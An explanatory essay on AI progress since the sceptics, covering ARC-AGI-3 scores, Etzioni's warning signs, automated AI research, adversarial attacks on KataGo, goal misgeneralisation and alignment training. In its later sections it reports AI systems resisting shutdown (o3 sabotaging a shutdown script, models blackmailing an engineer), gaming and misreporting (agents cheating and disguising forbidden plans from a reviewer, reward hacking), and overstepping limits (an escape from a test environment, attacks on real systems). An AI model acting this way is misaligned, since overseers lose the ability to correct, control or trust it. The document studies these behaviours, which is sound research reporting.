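In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the private games in two ways: with the standard harness, and with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
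| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The no-reasoning row also suggests that saved reasoning is only part of the explanation. If the model does no private reasoning at this setting, there is none to save, so most of the gain must come from how the adapter handles the record of earlier moves.

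The Next Web also criticised reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a mistake it had made itself. Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. On the standard harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months. The gap between scores with and without an adapter remained in December. Faisal gives GPT-6.2 Astra 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 97.5% with and 49.8% without.

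Both scores are useful. The foundation thinks a future general AI should be able to win with the plain harness, by deciding for itself what to write down. But human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter makes the comparison with them fairer. It is also closer to how companies deploy these models. The dismissal depends on what AI can do, so the higher score is more relevant to it, given that the adapter contains no hints about the games.

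### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could complete the games.

The records of play with the standard harness show part of how Astra did it. It wrote notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to plan how to lengthen and shorten coloured bars. In another trial, the foundation let it write and run code. In the maze game, Astra first wrote a route-finding program, then added rules for fighting the guards, modelled their patrols, and checked its predictions against the screen. A system that had only stored winning sequences from old games would not have needed such a model.

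The score measures effort only in actions, however, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. People cost far less than the model. The human testers received $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed, with no bonus for using few moves. Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, roughly 20 times as much. The foundation also calculated that the electricity to run a human brain, at 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. That comparison is skewed in people's favor because it leaves out their wages, while the model's price covers chips and staff as well as power. A harness called Retrodict cost much less than Astra's run, scoring 99.9% on the 25 public games for $654, or about $26 a game.

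The foundation called Astra's result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but did not claim that Astra was general AI. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was general AI. The games are small and closed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end, unlike most problems in ordinary life. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

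### What is left of the charge

Astra needed little experience of each new game, but it started with an enormous amount of prior learning. OpenAI does not publish how much text its models train on, but Meta trained Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a contest for language models that learn from child-sized amounts of text. Llama's total is more than 100,000 times larger. Evolution prepared people too, but the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Chollet's formula puts all of this in the denominator, and by that standard people are probably still much more efficient.

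Testing systems without pretraining is one way to measure how well AI learns unfamiliar tasks. CompressARC, which learns from a single puzzle at a time, solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes a small Transformer that scored 44% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It started from random weights and trained on only about a thousand puzzles for an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde argues that the benchmark is still unsolved if one excludes language models and systems trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles. These networks need far less data than the Atari player did, but they are far weaker than pretrained models.

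The critics were right that deep learning needs a lot of data to acquire skills, and it still does, but they were wrong about what this would prevent. In 2017 every task required its own training, and a network that had spent 925 hours on Frostbite had to start over on the next game. Pretraining takes much more data, but developers do it once, and every copy of the model can then learn new games from a few dozen moves. The need for data was a reason to think general AI was remote only if each new task would keep requiring that much data.

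In April 2026 the foundation argued for a narrower limit, that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Human reasoning, it argued, is not tied to knowledge in the same way. Astra's results five months later weaken the case for the first condition, because the private games were designed not to resemble anything familiar. However, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's training data for similar games. The games still met the second condition, since a level either ends or it doesn't. Office work, such as the tasks Epoch AI set, seldom gives such clear feedback.

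## What became of the warning signs that sceptics named?

Sceptics seldom said what would change their minds, but Etzioni did. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), an interview, he explained that he had tired of a "speculative back and forth" in which one side thought general AI was a long way off and the other replied that it could happen in five years. In February 2020 he therefore published a list of achievements that would warn people that human-level AI was coming. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. There were four:

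- **Machines that formulate their own learning problems.** Etzioni compared machine learning to baby penguins eating fish that their parents have caught and chewed. People choose the problem and prepare the data, and the machine does only "the last mile", a statistical calculation.
- **Self-driving cars at human level**, which would have to handle unusual situations, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street.
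- **AI doctors.** Reading scans would not be enough. The system would have to interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and cope with circumstances nobody had anticipated.
- **Substantive dialogue** on a rich topic.

Etzioni left victories at Go off his list of warning signs, which he called canaries, because people had done most of the framing of the problem. He also left out the full Turing test, since a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He wrote that until the warning signs began to appear, Ng was "entirely correct" to compare worrying about AI superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Once one appeared, he wrote, "we will have ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.

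### Conversation

To show how far AI was from holding a dialogue, Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what he should do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." He took this to mean that Alexa could not reason about sizes and so could not tell what "it" referred to.

Alexa was a poor choice for the test. Three months before the article appeared, a language model had come close to human accuracy on Winograd schemas, the type of problem on which Etzioni based his question. His example showed what a popular product could do, which was much less than the best research systems could do.

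GPT-3 did not impress him either. He was asked in October 2020 whether it could understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does, and he told Stanford HAI that the answer was "resoundingly no". He also said he would begin a serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and only then chat about films and the weather. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 1,410 out of 1,600 on the SAT. By then millions of people were having long conversations with ChatGPT about law, history and their own problems.

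This sign appeared about three years after Etzioni named it. Chatbots still made foolish mistakes in 2026, as the car-wash question showed, but he had asked only for a substantive conversation.

### Driving and medicine

Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, eight months after the article. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

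In 2025 Waymo's own researchers compared its cars' crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The distance is too short to establish how often the cars kill people. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would probably have caused fewer than one over that distance.

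The cars also drive only in areas that Waymo has mapped, whereas a person can drive in a city they have never seen. Staff can advise the cars when needed. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many of the cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. The cars meet Etzioni's standard on injuries where they operate, but not yet everywhere that people drive.

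AI doctors have made less progress towards doing the whole job. The best-known trial of diagnostic dialogue, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested AMIE, an experimental Google system. Actors played patients in 159 invented cases and consulted either AMIE or one of 20 primary-care doctors by text message. Specialists who read the results rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. But doctors do not usually work by text, and actors who have learned a case may describe symptoms more clearly than sick people do.

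In an Oxford experiment with 1,298 members of the public, language models from 2024 named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given written descriptions of medical cases. Participants who discussed the same cases with the models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without AI. This was partly because they left out important details, which an interviewer has to draw out. Newer models may do better, but Etzioni had good reason to list interviewing patients separately from medical knowledge, and this sign has only partly arrived.

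### Machines that set their own learning problems

Etzioni thought machines that formulate learning problems were probably the most interesting sign. He told Stanford HAI that such a program would decide what to learn, label the data and formulate the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces.

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, described AI agents that did much of this. Each agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8. Its job was to retrain a small language model to remove one fault, such as stating things it knows to be false or agreeing with whatever the user believes. The researchers studied ten such faults. For each one, the work went as follows:

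1. Four agents survey the research literature.
2. Five others start work in parallel. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model checks the code. It rejects methods that use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the result and posts it where all five agents can see it. They then try again, for up to 48 hours.

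The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of the tests. For example, closing 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would give an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero.

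For all ten faults, the leading method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas covering seven of the faults from 28 safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

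The contest favoured the agents, whose figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while people had up to eight hours to submit an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. The price difference, about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher, is easier to interpret.

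In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised that version's score on an audit of all ten faults to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full safety training. But Sonnet was optimising for that audit, so the score is weak evidence about other faults.

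Of the steps in Etzioni's description, the agents chose the loss function and built the data, often from the small model's own answers. People still chose the faults and the tests. Chen and colleagues restrict their conclusion to problems that researchers can already measure, and warn that the agents would have no target if a fault were new or rare. Anthropic made the same distinction in *When AI builds itself* (2026), writing that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude chooses goals.

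The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence on this sign comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

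The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation.

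Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. Some independent support comes from the fact that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

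Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. A doubled total is four units, and if computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, which is three times as much as before. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

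progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

so tripling that progress with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

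AI now does a large share of the research that improves AI, although people still set most of the goals. Etzioni wrote in 2020 that this warning sign, which he called a canary, "does not appear to be anywhere close to dying".

### Was there ample time?

The signs came close together and arrived by degrees:

| Sign | Early evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive dialogue | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Arrived |
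| Human-level driving | Driverless taxis near Phoenix, October 2020 | Arrived for safety in mapped areas, not for driving anywhere |
| AI doctors | First AMIE results, January 2024 | Partly: strong in trials by text, not across the whole job |
| Formulating learning problems | Automated researchers, 2026 | Partly: methods and data, but seldom goals |

Within weeks of Etzioni's article, Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the forecast *AI 2027*, had disputed its promise of ample time. In *Response to Oren Etzioni*, Kokotajlo (2020) largely agreed that the signs were good ones. He also agreed that machines would probably not formulate learning problems within ten years, a prediction that now looks too cautious. But he argued that if the signs mean human-level AI is close, they cannot also guarantee plenty of time. He compared Etzioni's policy to refusing to fund disease control until a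 local epidemic has begun to spread.

The time is ample only if the warning comes further ahead than the preparation takes, and Etzioni estimated neither period. He seems to have assumed that off-switches and red lines would be quick to design, which Kokotajlo called naive. Kokotajlo also pointed out that some knowledge is useful only early on. If one route to general AI is easier to make safe than another, people need to know this before the field commits to a route.

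Etzioni also argued that preparing for an unlikely catastrophe because it would be so terrible is a form of Pascal's wager, the case for believing in God merely because hell would be infinitely bad. Kokotajlo replied that the chance of human-level AI arriving soon was small but far larger than the chance of a car accident on a given day, which people wear seat belts to guard against. This answers the objection for anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's estimate, but Etzioni did not, so they still disagreed about how soon human-level AI was likely to arrive.

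It is still unknown how much warning these signs gave. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is close to fully automated by the end of that year. Both projections extend a short trend, and new obstacles could slow it, although METR saw none that would clearly do so over the next year. If research were fully automated at the end of 2027, the warning would have been five years long counting from ChatGPT's release, and little more than one year counting from the appearance of automated researchers.

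Etzioni's plan also depended on people noticing when a sign arrived. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies this question closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. From the public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clear only when the companies' unreleased models are included, and few outsiders can see those.

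Some preparation did take place. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of roughly the kind Etzioni wanted. It applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. On November 10, 2026, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already concluded that models from July might have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Thresholds are less useful if people learn months later that they may have crossed them.

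*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article from a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites a Financial Times report that the OpenAI team that judged whether models had become too dangerous no longer exists. About a week earlier, OpenAI had said it could no longer rule out that one of its models had hacking abilities at the highest danger level in its framework.

Off-switches have proved harder to make reliable than Etzioni expected. In 2025 Palisade Research, a safety group, gave OpenAI's o3 simple tasks and warned that a script would shut the computer down partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100.

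Automated researchers could make preparation both more urgent and faster, since they can also work on safety. But Chen and colleagues expect safety to improve more slowly than capability in some areas. A fault that appears only after days of independent work takes many long, expensive runs to study, while feedback on capability is usually easier to get.

### Choosing signs by what they unlock

Etzioni picked his signs by judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method:

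1. Ask experts from several fields what current systems lack, and turn each answer into a milestone.
2. Have them draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would make progress on the second possible.
3. Choose as warning signs the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck through which everything later has to pass.

"Artificial Canaries" (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) uses answers from Cremer's 25 interviews about the limits of deep learning to map how some AI capabilities could lead to others. In the map, for instance, handling abstract concepts leads to reasoning about unobservable things, which leads to reasoning about causes. Three milestones stand out: representing the parts of a situation separately so that they can be recombined, storing and reusing knowledge flexibly, and positing unobservable things such as intentions.

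By this standard, driving and medicine are weak signs. They are finished products that depend on many abilities, and a car that drives well does little to advance the rest of AI. A system could also have the necessary abilities years before roads, regulators and hospitals were ready for it. A machine that formulates learning problems is a much better sign, because progress there could speed up work in nearly every other area.

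The method has its own weaknesses. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the example map themselves, without the group of experts that the method calls for, and described it as far from definitive. Such a map can also mislead, as with flexible memory. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents carried only a file of notes from one round to the next, yet they made steady progress. A simple substitute can let AI get past a bottleneck before anybody removes it. Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledged that some milestones might lead to others so quickly that there would be little time to act, a weakness that Etzioni's promise shares.

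### What the critics say now

Etzioni now argues about safeguards for systems already in use. In October 2026 he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who warns of catastrophe from AI. According to *Etzioni on AI* (Etzioni, 2026), they disagreed over whether an OpenAI system's escape from its test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

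In 2025, Chollet said he had shortened his estimate of the time to general AI from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to new problems.

Other sceptics still object to the method. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to found a company that trains systems to predict how the physical world behaves, and he considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI. Brooks argued in a September 2025 essay that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands from videos of people, because videos carry no information about touch. That year, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and several colleagues tested models on simple grid puzzles. The best model matched people's accuracy when it received the grids as text, but the rules it gave were based on superficial features more often than people's were. None of these objections depends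 on how well language models do research, so METR's findings do not refute them. The objections also don't show that AI research will slow down, since that work needs neither hands nor a human style of reasoning.

In July 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated his old proposal to combine neural networks with symbols, since they did better when they could write and run code. In his view, tools, search and symbolic methods had removed limits that scaling alone could not remove.

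There is good evidence for part of this. On the ARC puzzles, long chains of reasoning helped far more than increasing model size had, and GPT-6 Astra wrote code to help it play the ARC games. The setup around a model also matters. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results, the improvement on one fault fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though the researchers ran each version only once.

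But the largest gains on Winograd schemas and on COGS, the test of new sentence structures, came from pretraining, without tools or search. And in 2018 Marcus had in mind systems whose designers build in symbols and rules, whereas these models learned in training to write programs and when to run them. Even if he is right about what was missing, developers found it within seven years and added it to the kind of network he had criticised, which is a reason to doubt that finding it had to take decades.

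## Is a brittle system safer or more dangerous?

The sceptics mostly used brittleness to argue about when general AI would arrive, but brittleness also affects how much harm an AI system can do. In 2018 Steven Walker, director of the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, called AI "a very fragile capability" and said its dangers did not keep him up at night, according to the Washington Post's *DARPA head on AI dangers* (2018).

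### Why fragility might reassure

To take control against people's will, an AI system would have to complete a long plan while people tried to stop it. They would change passwords, disconnect machines and set traps. These measures would keep putting the system in situations unlike its training data, where a brittle system fails.

Suppose a plan has n steps, the system completes each one with probability p, and a single failure ruins the plan. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is

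pⁿ

A system that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 200-step task about 13% of the time. One that is 95% reliable at each step completes it about once in 30,000 attempts. Failed attempts would also warn people that something was wrong.

The calculation assumes that the system cannot recover from a mistake. A system that is only 90% reliable but can try each step up to three times has a 99.9% chance of completing each step and an 82% chance of completing all 200. The calculation is therefore most reassuring where somebody is watching and would not allow a second attempt.

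The argument also assumes that distribution shift damages the system's abilities. But a system's goals and safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, come from training too. If those fail in a new situation while the abilities survive, brittleness makes the system more dangerous.

### Robustness as a safety problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, treated failures of this sort as accidents. An accident, in their sense, happens when a designer has a certain task in mind and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. This definition covers existing machines as well as future ones. The paper lists five research problems, which are easy to picture with a household cleaning robot:

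- Avoiding side effects: the robot should not knock over furniture to clean faster.
- Avoiding reward hacking, also called reward gaming: it should not exploit loopholes in the way its designers score its work.
- Scalable supervision: it should learn what its owner wants even if the owner can check only a little of its work.
- Safe exploration: it should not try dangerous actions just to see what happens.
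- Distributional shift: it should behave safely in a building unlike those it trained in.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives an example of reward gaming in which a robotic vacuum, rewarded for the dirt it collects, discovers that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. If a room contains 50 grams of dust and each gram earns a point, a vacuum that simply cleans the room earns at most 50 points. A vacuum that spills and collects five grams a minute passes that total after ten minutes and keeps earning points. A poor learner may never find this trick, so better learning can make the failure more likely.

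The same paper contrasts this with a failure of robustness, in which the vacuum breaks the first vase it encounters because nothing in its training showed that vases are fragile. The designers' reward may be fine in this case. More training on household objects would help with the vase, but it might also help the vacuum find new ways to cheat.

Dubhashi and Lappin praised *Concrete Problems* but dismissed the danger of superintelligence. They also wrote that reinforcement learning was perhaps the most suitable existing framework for Bostrom's paper clip machine, with the number of paper clips as its reward. The vacuum and the paper clip machine both maximise a badly chosen score, and they differ in how much they can do. Anyone who accepts that the vacuum's problem is real has therefore accepted part of the mechanism that makes the paper clip machine dangerous.

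*Concrete Problems* left open how well its categories fit accidents outside the laboratory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of those categories with real cases and finds aspects of the cases that such technical frameworks handle poorly.

### Superhuman at Go, and beaten by a weak player

Go is a good test of whether great skill brings robustness. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any person. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading professional, became the first player to beat it in an official game, and he had a two-stone head start, according to Cheon Byeong-hyeok (2026) in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo.

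Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat KataGo. An ordinary Go program learns by playing itself, but these opponents played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could also query the copy for its move in any position.

Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, with 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. KataGo had trained under those rules, but these wins might still be called a technicality, so the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second attacker.

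In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before every move, it lost 72% of games.

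The attacker lost to amateurs but beat KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts could also learn the ring attack and use it without a computer to beat several superhuman programs.

### Three attempts to repair it

The ring attack is a single, well-understood trick that people can readily teach a novice to avoid, so one would expect it to be easy to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences.

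KataGo's developer had already tried the first defense, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the attacker. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a Transformer. The Transformer program won two of three games against professionals.

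After each defence they trained new attackers. The table gives their results, except for the second row, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group. The number of positions is how many the defending program examined before each move:

| Defence | New attack | Positions | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Altered ring | 4,096 | 65% |
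| The same | Altered ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More such practice, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Altered ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The version of KataGo trained against the original ring attack never lost to it, and the separately trained attacker almost never won once the program looked further ahead. But a new attack always worked, often with a small fraction of the training the defender had received. Most of the new attacks used rings of a slightly different shape, which people find no harder to handle than the original. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the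 rules then prevent it from recapturing.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the program to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough attacks, so faster ways of finding them could help.

The Go program's failure resembles that of image classifiers on adversarial images, but a trade-off between skill and robustness can't explain it. Robust image classifiers tend to lose some ordinary accuracy, whereas a Go program doesn't have to play worse to resist attacks. The program was still vulnerable even though it played far better than any person. The attackers did have a great advantage, because they could practise against a copy that never learned from its defeats.

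### The agent that ran past the coin

KataGo lost because its skill failed on rings. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a failure in which the system keeps its skill. It used CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward.

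In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Two goals therefore fitted the training equally well:

R = reach the coin
R′ = reach the right-hand end of the level

An agent pursuing either goal would have earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one the designers meant. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

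This is goal misgeneralisation: a trained system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The formal definition depends only on behaviour. Let τ be the path an agent takes. Then p_agent(τ) is the probability of that path for a system pursuing some reward, and p_device(τ) is its probability for a system that merely follows fixed responses. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

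p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The claim is that a goal explains the agent's path better than a list of reflexes does, which doesn't show whether the agent wants anything. Langosco and colleagues could calculate these probabilities only for a very simple grid world, because the calculation is infeasible for a game like CoinRun.

The problem can be hard to see from scores alone. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and then got the coin in 59.13% of new levels where it had been moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a player running right often bumps into the coin by accident. The trained agent may have scored 3.63 points higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

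In the other experiments, agents learned different wrong goals. One that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys became plentiful, the agent often gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless. It pursued keys, which were a means to the reward, as if they were the goal. Langosco and colleagues compare this to people, who evolved to have descendants but care more about things like food and love.

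Simple changes greatly reduced the problem. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to find them anywhere. But to make such changes, designers have to know which two things always occur together. That is obvious for a coin and a wall, but a complex job may contain many such pairs that nobody has noticed.

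As in shortcut learning, the cause is that the training data fit more than one rule. The consequences can be worse because an agent acts. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause only accidents, whereas one that skilfully pursues a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their own agents only missed coins and cheese, so the experiments prove that the mechanism exists but provide little evidence of how often it would matter elsewhere.

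### When alignment training does not carry over

Companies train language models to behave well, for instance to refuse harmful requests and accept human oversight. This alignment training also relies on examples, and a model may behave differently in situations the examples do not cover.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved badly in invented dilemmas. In one, a model blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined why Anthropic's Claude 4 models misbehaved in this way. Nearly all of their safety training examples were ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas the model worked as an agent, reading emails and using software tools.

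The researchers concluded that the model had fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this conclusion. The model's abilities carried over to the new setting, since it could find compromising information in the emails and use it, but the good behaviour it had learned in chats did not reliably do so.

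Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training of several kinds. They measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas, which offered it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amount of training is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
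| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test nearly eliminated bad behaviour on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model was safe. Kutasov and colleagues call this approach risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing most of them.

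The advice examples worked better. In them, a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, so they resembled the test much less. Yet they reduced misbehaviour on the test as much as test-like training that used 28 times as many tokens. The model trained on them also did best overall in the separate audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. In the last stage of preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that stage, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

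Kutasov and colleagues think the advice taught reasons as well as correct actions, though they say they do not fully understand why their methods work. Other varied material helped too. In one experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

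These results closely parallel CoinRun. Good behaviour in one kind of dilemma is consistent with many underlying rules, from "act honestly" to "refuse when a situation looks like this test". Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed directly that examples of good behaviour do not determine a model's values. Two models given identical alignment training came to hold different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

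The problem remained at the end of the year. In December, Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. OpenAI published several cases of its own agents misbehaving in 2026.

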